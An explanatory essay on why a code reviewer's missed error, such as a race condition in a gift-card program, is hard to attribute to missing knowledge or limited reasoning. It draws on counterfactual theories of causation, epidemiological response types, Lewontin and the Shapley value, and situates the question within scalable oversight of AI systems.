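# Why Missing Knowledge and Limited Reasoning Are Hard to Separate as Causes of an Evaluator's Missed Error

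## What a missed error is and the two usual explanations for it

A missed error is a mistake that a person or an AI model fails to catch when checking AI-written work. People who investigate one tend to conclude that the checker either did not know enough or did not think far enough. They use this distinction to decide how to improve the checking, but in many cases nobody can tell which explanation is right.

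In a simple example, a shop asks an AI coding model for a program that handles gift cards. When a customer pays, the program reads the card's balance from the database, checks that it covers the purchase, subtracts the price and writes the new balance back. A human reviewer reads the code and approves it. Some weeks later, two family members use the same card, which holds 100 euros, on two phones at the same moment. One purchase costs 30 euros and the other 50. Both requests read a balance of 100 before either writes a new one, so one writes 70, the other writes 50, and the later write replaces the earlier one. The card ends up with 50 or 70 euros instead of 20. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run.

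The reviewer's colleagues disagree about what went wrong. One says she did not know about this kind of fault. Another doubts this, since everyone on the team knows that a server handles many requests at once. He thinks she traced a single request from start to finish without tracing a second one alongside it.

The example is invented, but race conditions like it are ordinary faults. They are among the bugs that, as Huang, Mahmud and Pasareanu (2026) point out in *CONCUR*, do not occur in sequential code. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that concurrency faults made up between 1.26% and 9.81% of the bugs in Java code from five language models of that time. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) describes a fault similar to the gift-card one in a live messaging system. A change meant to speed up the program lengthened the time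 between reading some rows and writing them. Another process deleted rows during that time, and the run aborted before it had sent any messages.

How often reviewers miss such faults is less clear. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) quotes a developer who said in an interview that a race condition was "borderline impossible to catch on the fly". *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) reports 73 race conditions that reviewers caught in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, and 10 that escaped them, but these counts do not give a detection rate. The study found the caught ones by searching review comments for security terms that included "race" and "racy", and the escaped ones in a separate list of security bugs that the project had already fixed. Neither count includes races that nobody has yet discovered.

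### The terms

An evaluator is the person or model that judges whether a piece of AI work is correct. A missed error is a real error that the evaluator did not report after examining the work. Calling an error real requires a ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that does not depend on the evaluator under test. The shop's accounts supply one in the gift-card case, but a ground truth is sometimes harder to get. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a race condition in the Firefox browser that the error-detection tool did not report, even though a recorded run went through the relevant code. Someone found the missing synchronisation only by comparing the source with the later repair.

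A knowledge deficit means the evaluator lacks a fact, concept or learned pattern needed to see the error. The gift-card reviewer has one if she does not know that two requests can overlap, or that a database will let a second request read a value that the first is about to change. A reasoning limit means the evaluator cannot make, or does not complete, the inferences needed to see the error. The reviewer has one if she knows both facts but does not work out what happens when the requests overlap.

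The reasoning is short in this case. Each request reads the balance once and writes it once, so the four steps of two requests can run in six orders. Two of these are safe because one request finishes before the other starts. The other four lose a payment. With three simultaneous requests, there are 90 orders. A reviewer who has seen the pattern before, a read followed by a write with nothing to keep other requests out, doesn't need to go through any of them. She recognises the pattern, which psychologists would call a chunk or a schema (a familiar pattern stored in long-term memory), and has almost nothing left to infer. A reviewer who has never seen it might still find the fault if she is patient and understands how servers and databases behave.

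A reviewer can't find every error by that second route. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests in which the AI model Claude reviewed faulty functions without a specification of what they should do. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular business domain ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and in all five runs Claude raised a side issue about sorting and declared the implementation correct. If the right method is a convention of the trade, a reviewer can't work it out from the code, and "knowledge deficit" is a fair name for the miss. The gift-card fault is harder to classify because a reviewer can find it by either route.

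People in other fields give the same two explanations. *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review* (2017) surveyed software-engineering researchers about why some reviews of scientific papers were faulty. Two reasons stood out among 276 mentions, that reviewers had not allotted enough time (24%) and that they did not know the topic well enough (22%). Developers surveyed for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) named insufficient security knowledge as the main obstacle, with time pressure and fatigue lower on the list. These surveys record what people believe causes misses, and few respondents can have tested that belief by changing one factor and repeating the review.

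### Why the diagnosis matters

Much of the interest in these misses comes from scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for their supervisors to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, which moved the emphasis from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both limits, reporting that human supervision scales badly when people can't keep up with an AI agent's pace or don't know enough about the field it is working in. The methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits* found progress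 in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

A supervisor who blames missing knowledge will provide reference material, training or specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) extends the use of specialists to tasks beyond any single expert by estimating an AI system's performance from the weak judgements that people with partial expertise can still give. If the supervisor blames limited reasoning instead, they will allow more time, supply critiques of the work or divide the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two 2018 proposals for dividing tasks, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which break a hard evaluation into simpler questions that people can supervise. Another method is debate, in which competing AI agents argue for and against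 a claim and a human judge weighs the arguments without having to do the whole task.

Misdiagnosing the cause of a missed error can lead to the wrong remedy. An extra hour may do little for a gift-card reviewer who doesn't know that requests can overlap, and a handbook chapter on race conditions may do little for one who already understands them well. Pinto similarly argues that AI agents that debug databases need a better model if their mistakes are failures of reasoning, but that a larger model "addresses the wrong problem" if they lack access to the evidence.

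Pinto's own classification shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. He examined eight incidents in which the agent Claude Code looked for the cause of a database fault. Five of them depended on simultaneous operations. In all five, the agent lacked access to some evidence from the running system, and in four it also made what Pinto codes as a reasoning error. One of the four concerned a database command that undoes unfinished work. The agent wrote in a code comment that the command was safe to use between two attempts at an operation, but the software library's documentation describes it differently. Pinto counts this as faulty reasoning because the agent could have consulted the documentation. Judged by what the agent had in mind when it wrote the comment, however, the error could equally be attributed to a missing fact. Pinto acknowledges that he coded the incidents alone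 and had taken part in them, but a second coder would not remove this difficulty, because both labels fit everything in the record.

### Failing to look

The two explanations also leave out the case where an evaluator has the knowledge and can make the inference but never considers the question.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants, most of them software developers, a code change with a security flaw: it accepted outside input without checking it. The flaw could be detected from the code shown. On a first reading, 66 people found it. The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 found it, several of whom said they had first been checking for correct code or good programming practice and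 had not been thinking about security. The other 60 never found the flaw, and the reasons they gave included both lack of knowledge and lack of attention.

A later experiment supports this. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them an estimated eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests that reviewers pay less attention to the last files in a long review. They may also look less carefully because they trust the author or want to finish. So before we argue about what the gift-card reviewer knew or how far she reasoned, it makes sense to ask whether she considered simultaneous requests at all.

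### Three meanings of "they cannot be separated"

Suppose she did consider them, and the colleagues still cannot agree. Someone may then say that knowledge and reasoning cannot be separated. This could mean three different things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

One claim is that knowledge and reasoning are not two distinct things. Recalling that an unprotected read and write is dangerous looks like knowledge, and seeing that particular lines of code are an unprotected read and write looks like reasoning, but perhaps a person who really had the knowledge would see it in those lines. Some researchers treat the difference as a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving information through intermediate steps such as inference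 or comparison, and it places test tasks on a continuum between the two. A continuum does not establish that they are the same, because its two ends can still be different things. Better evidence for the claim would be that every attempt to separate them fails, so that no group of evaluators differs in one while matching in the other, and no measurement tracks one alone. It would count against the claim if, for example, one reviewer could state the rule about unprotected writes but failed to apply it, while another had never heard the rule but found the fault by tracing the steps.

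According to the interaction claim, knowledge and reasoning are distinct, but the effect of each depends on the level of the other. Suppose the reviewer had ten minutes and did not know the pattern. She would still have missed the error with only an hour to work or only a lesson on race conditions, but would have caught it with both. Then it makes no sense to ask whether the miss was 60% ignorance and 40% haste. Evidence for this claim requires varying both factors together. If extra time helps informed reviewers much more than uninformed ones, knowledge and time interact.

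Weaker findings can be mistaken for evidence that knowledge and reasoning capacity interact. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 developers, nearly all professionals, and measured working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at one moment, in 45 of them. Its capacity had a moderate association with finding defects that require a reviewer to combine several parts of the code, and almost none with finding other defects. This result shows that the benefit of a larger memory depends on the kind of defect, but not whether it also depends on what the reviewer knows. Baum and colleagues also cite work by Bergersen and Gustafsson in which working memory affected programming performance through programming knowledge. Such a causal chain can exist without any interaction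 between memory and knowledge.

The remaining claim is that even if knowledge and reasoning are separable in principle, every way an experimenter has of changing one also changes the other. A page about race conditions would give the gift-card reviewer a new fact, but if it works through an example, it also does part of her tracing for her. Another hour would let her trace more orders of events, but she could also use it to remember a similar bug from an old job. Even the warning in the 2021 experiment did not test attention alone, because participants also got a second reading and had by then seen a definition of a software vulnerability. To support this claim, a researcher would measure both factors after each manipulation and show that both had changed. A single manipulation shown to change only one factor would refute the claim for that setting.

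The claim that time helps informed reviewers more than uninformed ones is in tension with the claim that no manipulation can add time without adding knowledge. An experimenter would need such a manipulation to show the first claim, so anyone who holds both has to explain how they learned that the benefit of time depends on knowledge.

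## Defining the cause of a miss by what would have fixed it

The gift-card reviewer's colleagues could make progress by agreeing on how to define the cause of her miss. One proposal is to define it by what would have fixed the miss. A knowledge deficit was the cause if she would have caught the error given the missing knowledge and nothing else changed, and a reasoning limit was the cause if she would have caught it by reasoning further with nothing else changed. Both conditions are counterfactuals, meaning they concern what would have happened if some factor had been different.

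The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built on that remark a theory in which one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. He decides what would have happened by comparing how closely possible situations resemble the actual one. "If she had known, she would have caught it" is true if some situation in which she knows and catches the fault is closer to what really happened than any in which she knows and still misses it. So we picture the same woman, the same code and the same ten minutes, and change only what she knows about simultaneous requests.

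Lewis confined his theory to events such as battles and kisses. A lack of knowledge is not obviously an event, and neither is a miss, which is a failure to report something. The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) handles absences better. In his account, roughly, one factor causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, a gardener's failure to water a plant then counts as a cause of its death, because changing whether he waters it changes whether it dies. It does not count as a cause under theories that require a transfer of energy or momentum from cause to effect. Anyone who wants to say that ignorance caused a miss therefore has a reason to prefer Woodward's account.

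Woodward also specifies what "all else unchanged" requires. The intervention alone must set the value of the factor. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the factor. The intervention must also leave the outcome's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention through the factor to the outcome.

That exception applies when a reviewer learns the pattern of an unprotected read and write and so has less to trace. The shorter tracing is an effect of her new knowledge, so it lies on the path, and an experimenter need not prevent it. Under the definition, the whole improvement therefore counts as an effect of knowledge, even though the knowledge helped by making the reasoning easier.

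### Five types of miss

Two possible fixes for the gift-card miss are a lesson on race conditions before the review and an extra hour for the review. They give four conditions: no fix, the lesson alone, the hour alone, and both. The reviewer either catches or misses the fault in each condition, so there are 16 possible patterns of results.

Epidemiologists use the same scheme for two exposures and a disease. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) credits Greenland and Poole with the systematic analysis of the 16 patterns. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* (Suzuki, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2013) calls each pattern a response type and shows that only six remain if neither factor ever prevents the outcome. Here the outcome is catching the error. In one of the six types, the reviewer catches it under every condition, even without a fix, so only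 the other five are types of miss.

| Type of miss | Lesson alone | Hour alone | Lesson and hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only by knowledge | catches | misses | catches |
| Fixed only by time | misses | catches | catches |
| Fixed by either | catches | catches | catches |
| Fixed only by both together | misses | misses | catches |
| Fixed by neither | misses | misses | misses |

The assumption that neither fix ever does harm is plausible for most reviews, but it can fail if, for instance, a reviewer uses an extra hour to talk herself out of a correct suspicion. The table also assumes there is a ground truth, since without one nobody could tell a catch from a false alarm.

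The definition gives one cause when only the lesson or only the hour would have fixed the miss. The colleague who blames missing knowledge is right if it was the lesson, and the one who blames unfinished tracing is right if it was the hour.

If either fix would have worked, this definition gives the miss two causes. The reviewer would have caught the fault if she had known the pattern or had the hour, so she missed it only because she lacked both. The real gift-card case could easily be like this, since a reviewer can find that fault by either route. In that case, each colleague has identified a cause but is wrong to rule out the other's explanation.

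The opposite problem arises when the evaluator would have caught the error only with both the lesson and the extra hour. Either one alone would not have prevented the miss, so the definition, read literally, counts neither her ignorance nor her shortage of time as a cause, although nothing else stood in her way. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each of two factors was enough for the outcome. Lewis declined to discuss cases where the two factors have an equal claim to be the cause, saying he had no firm opinions about them.

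Interventionists handle the difficulty by holding one factor at a chosen value while they vary the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a geneticist who suspects that a second group of genes takes over whenever the first is inactive. To test this, the geneticist keeps the second group inactive while varying the first. Likewise, the hour and the lesson each make the difference once the reviewer has the other, so both lacks count as causes again. This verdict seems sensible, but it doesn't settle the argument in favour of either colleague.

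When neither the lesson nor the hour would have fixed the miss, something else was responsible, at least for these amounts of teaching and time. She may have trusted the author and skimmed the file. If so, she would have skimmed it even after a lesson, and she would not have used the hour.

The "either" and "both together" types are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that ignorance and haste combined to cause the miss. Pearce and Greenland quote the epidemiologist Miettinen's definition of synergism as the existence of cases where "both risk factors are needed for the effect". This describes the "both together" type if the effect is catching the error and the factors are the two fixes. But if the effect is the miss and the factors are missing knowledge and limited reasoning, it describes the "either" type, since the miss needed both.

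### Which fixes count

If telling a reviewer the answer counts as supplying knowledge, then defining the cause of a miss by what would have fixed it makes nearly every miss a knowledge deficit, and the diagnosis is worthless. Suppose a reviewer missed a race condition, but would have reported it if a colleague had told her that one line reads a balance that another request may change before the next line writes it. The definition seems to imply that she missed the fault because she lacked knowledge. But the same remark would have fixed almost any reviewer's miss, including that of an expert on race conditions who had merely hurried.

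Restricting which interventions count solves this problem only if the factor being tested is the reviewer's general knowledge. Woodward rules out interventions that affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the factor. In a drug trial, for example, patients may recover because being treated has a placebo effect, even though the drug itself does nothing. The colleague's remark likewise leads to the right verdict without passing through the reviewer's understanding of simultaneous requests, since she could repeat the remark without following it. But if the factor is information of any kind, no rule about routes excludes the remark, because the remark gives her information.

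So anyone applying the definition first has to say what sort of knowledge they mean. A workable rule is that the lesson may contain only what a teacher could have written before seeing the program. Even then, the choice of lesson can reveal a little about the program. If she is given a page about race conditions just before the review, she learns the pattern but can also guess that the code contains one. A manual of thirty common faults would give her much less of a clue. Help with reasoning needs a similar restriction, because someone who lays out the steps of the two requests in the order that causes the failure has done the reasoning for her rather than increased her capacity to reason.

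The amount of each fix matters as well, more than the table of types suggests. Suppose the reviewer spent ten minutes on the code and would have needed 90 minutes to find the fault unaided. Suppose a brief lesson would have cut this to 25 minutes, and a thorough one to eight. The type of her miss then depends on which lesson we imagine and how long we imagine giving her in total:

| | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
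|---|---|---|---|
| Brief lesson | fixed by neither | fixed only by both together | fixed only by time |
| Thorough lesson | fixed only by knowledge | fixed only by knowledge | fixed by either |

The numbers are invented, but all five types come from the same reviewer reading the same program on the same afternoon. Enough of either fix may repair almost any miss. Given a month, for example, she could teach herself the subject and run experiments on the code.

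This does not make the definition useless. It means that a claim about causes has to state a baseline and a contrast, as the interventionist account already requires. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the effect of a factor is the difference between the outcome at one value and the outcome at another, in stated circumstances. Write Y = 1 for a catch and Y = 0 for a miss. The effect of the thorough lesson on a ten-minute review is then

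Y(thorough lesson, 10 minutes) − Y(no lesson, 10 minutes) = 1 − 0 = 1.

For the brief lesson, the same difference is zero. "She missed it because she didn't know" is shorthand for a statement of this kind, and two people who assume different amounts can disagree about the cause while agreeing on every fact. The definition doesn't specify the amounts, and there is no natural way to decide how much text is equivalent to an hour. A team could reasonably use the lesson and the hour that it could actually have provided.

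The colleague who blames missing knowledge may mean that the reviewer would have seen the fault at once if she had been a specialist in concurrent programming. That is probably true, but a specialist with years of practice also reads code faster, expects different faults, and might never have joined this team. Such a specialist differs from the reviewer in far more than one piece of knowledge.

Lewis gives a reason to read the counterfactual more narrowly. He argues that to imagine an event away with the least departure from what really happened, it is normally best to keep history as it was until just before the event and change it there. On that reading, "if she had known" means that she came to know shortly before opening the file, with her career up to then unchanged. This is easy to imagine and arrange for a single fact, but much harder for a pattern that people learn only from many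 examples. Nobody can teach her such a pattern in a morning, and it isn't clear how much else about her would stay the same if someone could. Lewis accepted that the vagueness of "similar" carries over into causation, and this vagueness seems to be a serious problem when the missing knowledge is expertise. A theorist can stipulate a reviewer who has the specialist's patterns and nothing else of the specialist, but an employer has to train her, which changes more than what she knows.

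### From cure to cause

The remedy for a miss may not reveal its cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache caused by lack of sleep. Suppose a code reviewer has known about race conditions for years but misses one because she hurries and stops after tracing a single request. Someone then gives her a page on race conditions, and she reads the program again and finds the fault. The page helps because it lets her match the code against a pattern instead of tracing it, but her team could wrongly conclude that she hadn't known about such faults.

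The fix-based definition does not by itself prevent this mistake. If taking an aspirin in time would have spared the sleepless person the headache, then the headache depended on not taking one, and the lack of aspirin is among its causes. A defender can accept this and reply that it is one cause among very many. Likewise, the miss would not have happened if a second reviewer had read the file, or if a testing tool had fired two purchases at once, so under the definition both absences are also causes. Baltimore (2011) cites Peter Menzies's name for the general complaint, "the problem of profligate causation". Lewis's broad notion of cause admits far more absences than common sense does, and Lewis admitted he had nothing to offer on how people pick out one cause and call it "the" cause.

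We can shorten the list by stating a baseline for what the evaluator knew. If she already knew as much as a reviewer of payment code ordinarily knows, a lesson that takes her beyond that level is a remedy, like aspirin for a headache, and its success does not show that she had a deficit. But someone has to set the ordinary level, and that requires a judgment about what reviewers should know.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people already choose causes this way. A student who failed a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her. When something abnormal happens, they argue, people consider what would have happened if something more normal had taken its place. If the outcome would have been different, they call the abnormal thing the cause.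 "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

In one experiment, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she later finds none left when she needs one. Assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are not. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, against 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem would not have arisen if either had left a pen. A wish to blame somebody can't be the whole explanation, because a later study with 3,422 participants found a similar difference for wires, which people don't blame. In that study, a machine short-circuited because two wires touched a battery at the same time, when only one of them was supposed to be there. Agreement averaged 4.9 for the misplaced wire and 2.7 for the other.

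Another of their cases is closer to code review. Lauren and Jane work in a factory, where oiling the machines is Lauren's job, not Jane's. Nobody oils one of the machines, and it breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, average agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown was 3.34, compared with 0.37 for Jane. Hitchcock and Knobe think people have good reason to judge this way, because sending Jane to oil the machine might disrupt her own work, while getting Lauren to do it restores the arrangement the factory relies on.

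The same reasoning applies to a gift-card miss that either fix would have prevented. If the shop expects everyone who reviews payment code to understand race conditions, and the reviewer didn't, people will name her ignorance as the cause. If she met that standard but a manager had cut the usual half hour to ten minutes, they will name the lack of time. And if a database specialist was supposed to check every balance update and skipped this one, he is in Lauren's position, and both colleagues should have been discussing him instead of the reviewer.

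The drawback is that the cause now depends on the shop's rules. Two shops with different rules could have identical reviewers who miss identical faults and would benefit from identical fixes, yet one miss would count as ignorance and the other as haste. Hitchcock and Knobe can accept this because they claim only to explain why a concept that works this way is useful, not to analyse what causation is. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, disputes that a normative theory of causation follows from the fact that people's causal judgements are sensitive to norms, and argues that a theory without norms has better support.

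Norms also don't settle which cause was responsible when the reviewer met both standards or neither. For a language model reviewer, there may be no agreed standard of what it ought to know, only a comparison with what similar models usually catch. Identifying the departure from a norm also doesn't always identify the repair that would cost least. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a rival proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. In the gift card example, that might be the programmer who could have locked the balance during a purchase.

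For a team that wants to learn from a miss, it seems better to separate the question of what would have fixed it from the question of what reviewers should already have had. A manager learns more from "Either a lesson or an extra half hour would have fixed it, and we expect reviewers to have had the lesson" than from "the cause was ignorance", and someone who rejects that expectation can still use the first half.

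### Why nobody can observe the type of a single miss

Even if the colleagues agree on the lesson, the amount of time and the norm, they still have to find out which type of miss this was. They observed only one of the four conditions, the review without either fix, in which she missed the fault. They did not see what she would have done in the other three. Suzuki et al. point out that nobody can observe an individual's response type, a limit researchers call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

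The colleagues might ask her to review the code again, giving her the extra hour first and then the lesson if she still misses the fault. If she finds it with the hour alone, the miss was of the "time only" or the "either" type. They can no longer find out which, because she now knows where the fault is and they can't test the lesson on its own. If she finds it only after the lesson, the miss was of the "knowledge only" or the "both together" type, and they can't tell which because she has had both fixes. They learn the type only if she misses the fault even after both. Starting with the lesson leaves the corresponding ambiguities.

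Even that is optimistic, because asking someone to look again suggests there is something to find, much as the warning did in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues.

The colleagues could instead give her a different program with a similar fault, or give the same program to a reviewer with similar training. Both tests assume a similarity that nobody can check in her case. She may respond differently to the second program, especially if she learned something from the first. The other reviewer may also need a different fix despite having similar training.

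A language model that keeps no memory between sessions can be shown the same program afresh under all four conditions, so this obstacle applies mainly to people. But a model's answers can vary from run to run on identical input. When they do, the model has a probability of catching the error under each condition, and no single row of the table describes it. A person's performance may also depend partly on chance, in which case sorting her miss into one of the five types was already a simplification.

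Researchers can randomly assign many reviewers to the four conditions and compare how many catch the error in each. The comparison gives evidence of how common each type of miss is in the group, but it doesn't show which type this reviewer's miss was.

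## Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Suppose researchers run this comparison on a large pool of reviewers with similar training. Everyone reads the same program, which contains one race condition. The researchers randomly assign each reviewer to get reference material on common faults, an extra hour, both or neither. The table shows, with invented numbers, the share of each group that finds the fault.

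| | No extra time | Extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| No reference material | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reference material | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The reference material and the hour together raise the detection rate by 0.60, but the share we assign to each depends on which we count first. If we count the reference material first, it adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, which leaves 0.50 for the hour. If we count the hour first, it adds only 0.05, which leaves 0.55 for the reference material. Neither order is correct, because the reviewers who had both kinds of help got them together.

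### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Lewontin (2006) uses two pairs of workmen to explain why interacting causes have no fixed shares in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure what each contributed by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was writing about nature and nurture, and he thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. When an event has interacting causes, he concluded, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

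Counting works for the two bricklayers because one man lays his 300 bricks whether or not the other turns up. Lewontin calls this additivity, meaning that one factor makes the same difference at every level of the other. If the two kinds of help were additive, reviewers with both would find the fault at a rate of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reference material would then get 0.10 and the hour 0.05, whichever was added first, and this would answer the manager's question. But the actual rate is 0.70, so the two kinds of help are not additive.

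Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, finds the same condition in physics. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, the acceleration they produce together is the sum of what each would produce alone, so asking what gravity contributed gives the same answer as asking what difference it made. For the reviewers, the two questions differ, because the two kinds of help would add 0.15 in total if each acted alone but add 0.60 together. We can still ask what difference the reference material made in given circumstances, but there is no separate amount that it contributed.

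Lewontin also warns against confusing the problem of dividing an effect among interacting causes with that of choosing between alternative causes. A doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from the combined action of many ordinary genes and the environment, and evidence may favour one answer. The gift-card reviewer's colleagues argue as though ignorance and haste were alternatives in this sense. They could be, if a lesson would have fixed her miss and an extra hour would not, or the reverse. If she needed both, the miss cannot be divided into a fixed share for each cause.

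### Strength relative to a contrast

Another philosopher, Robert Northcott, thinks this scepticism goes too far. His *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008) defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. The same subtraction gave the effect of the thorough lesson on a ten-minute review. It applies to both single cases and groups, whether or not the causes interact.

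We can measure the difference a worker made to a wall once we specify what would have happened without him. Suppose one man mixes mortar, another lays bricks, and together they build a wall of 600 bricks in a day. They would have laid 500 bricks if a novice had mixed the mortar, and 200 if a novice had laid the bricks. Compared with a novice, then, the mixer made a difference of 100 bricks and the bricklayer a difference of 400. Compared with having nobody do his job, each man made a difference of 600, since the wall could not be built without both of them.

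Each man can be given the whole wall without double counting, because the strengths of the two causes are not parts of one sum. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, answers the double-counting objection using a corn plant 145 cm tall. The plant would have had no height without its genes, and none without an environment, so each gets the full 145 cm. Northcott replies that the strength of the two together is a further comparison, with neither present, and it also comes to 145 cm. No cause or combination of causes therefore gets more than the total effect.

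People do add up the shares of interacting causes, but the total can exceed the whole effect. Among the reviewers with both kinds of help, taking away the reference material would lower the detection rate by 0.55, and taking away the hour would lower it by 0.50. These add up to 1.05, although taking away both would lower the rate by only 0.60. Epidemiologists see the same problem with smoking and asbestos. In a hypothetical group that Pearce and Greenland describe, 21 of 35 cases of disease needed both exposures and nine more needed only smoking. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases. Removing asbestos would prevent the same 21, plus any that needed only asbestos, so the percentages of cases prevented sum to more than 100.

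The choice of contrast can also reverse the ranking. Northcott imagines a farmer who can spend a fixed sum on either better seed or better fertiliser. If the seed would raise the average height of her plants by 2.5 cm and the fertiliser would raise it by 7.5 cm, she should buy fertiliser. If the available options were instead a seed that adds 5 cm and a fertiliser that adds 3 cm, she should buy seed. Whether seed or fertiliser is the stronger cause of height therefore depends on which alternatives to her current seed and fertiliser are being considered.

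The contrast must also specify what the other cause would have done. In an example that Northcott takes from Sober, Sherlock Holmes shoots his enemy Moriarty, and Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference to whether Moriarty died if the alternative was nobody firing, but none if the alternative was Watson firing. Similarly, if either the reference material or the hour would have been enough for a reviewer to catch the error, the reference material made all the difference compared with no help, but none if her manager would otherwise have given her the hour.

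Northcott rejects Sober's conclusion that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility, because he thinks one formula covers both physics and biology. He seems to be right that interacting causes can be compared. But his formula gives a list of differences, each with its own contrast and background, and these need not add up to the total effect. Saying that the gain was 54% due to knowledge and 46% due to time therefore requires a further rule.

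### The Shapley value

One such rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to value each member's part in a joint undertaking. Each member gets the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the members could join. With two kinds of help there are only two orders:

| Order of counting | Reference material | Extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material first | 0.10 | 0.50 |
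| Hour first | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.325 | 0.275 |

The averages add up to 0.60, so they can serve as shares, and they give the 54% and 46% above. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that interchangeable members get equal amounts.

Splitting the gain into three parts shows what this condition does. The reference material alone adds 0.10, the hour alone adds 0.05, and the remaining 0.45 appears only when both are present. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes this division, which epidemiologists use for the joint effect of two exposures, and leaves the last part undivided as the amount due to interaction. The Shapley value assigns half of that part, 0.225, to each side. This even split comes from a fairness rule, not from observing that reviewers drew equally on the two, and it would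 be the same whatever the two kinds of help were.

The shares also depend on how we count the causes. Suppose the reference material comes on two sheets, each useless without the other, and someone counts the sheets as separate kinds of help. The joint gain of 0.45 is then split three ways, with 0.15 for each sheet and 0.15 for the hour. The hour's share falls from 0.275 to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and the two sheets get 0.40 between them, even though no reviewer has done anything differently. It would therefore be a mistake to use the Shapley value to estimate what share of the missed errors was due to ignorance. A manager could still use it to divide a bonus between the people who wrote the reference material and those who freed up the time, if everyone had agreed beforehand on who counted as a contributor.

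### Percentages of variation

In most of his article, Lewontin attacks another method biologists used to get percentages. They ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. Their technique, analysis of variance, averages the effect of each factor over whatever mixture of the other factor the population contains. Lewontin objects that the result describes that population at that time and doesn't explain how the causes work.

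The shares can change greatly with how many reviewers have each kind of help. Suppose half of a team's members have the reference material and nine in ten have the extra hour, with no connection between the two. For the four detection rates above, analysis of variance attributes 85% of the variance in those rates (the average squared distance from their mean) to the reference material, 9% to time and 6% to the interaction. If instead nine in ten have the reference material and half have the hour, the shares are 14% for the reference material, 79% for time and 7% for the interaction. A manager who compared the two results would think that one team lacked knowledge and the other lacked time for thought, although reviewers on both teams would respond to the same help in the same way.

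In disease, too, a cause that works only in combination with another factor appears stronger where that factor is more common. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) treats this dependence as a basic principle of epidemiology.

Lewontin shows that equalising a factor can make the total variation larger, so a factor's percentage of the variance is not the amount that would disappear if everyone were equal in that factor. Take a team in which half the members have the reference material and only one in ten has the extra hour. If the manager gives everybody the hour, she removes all the variation in time. But for most of her reviewers, detection rates with and without the reference material previously differed by only 0.10, and now they differ by 0.55 for everyone. The variance in detection rates rises more than fourfold.

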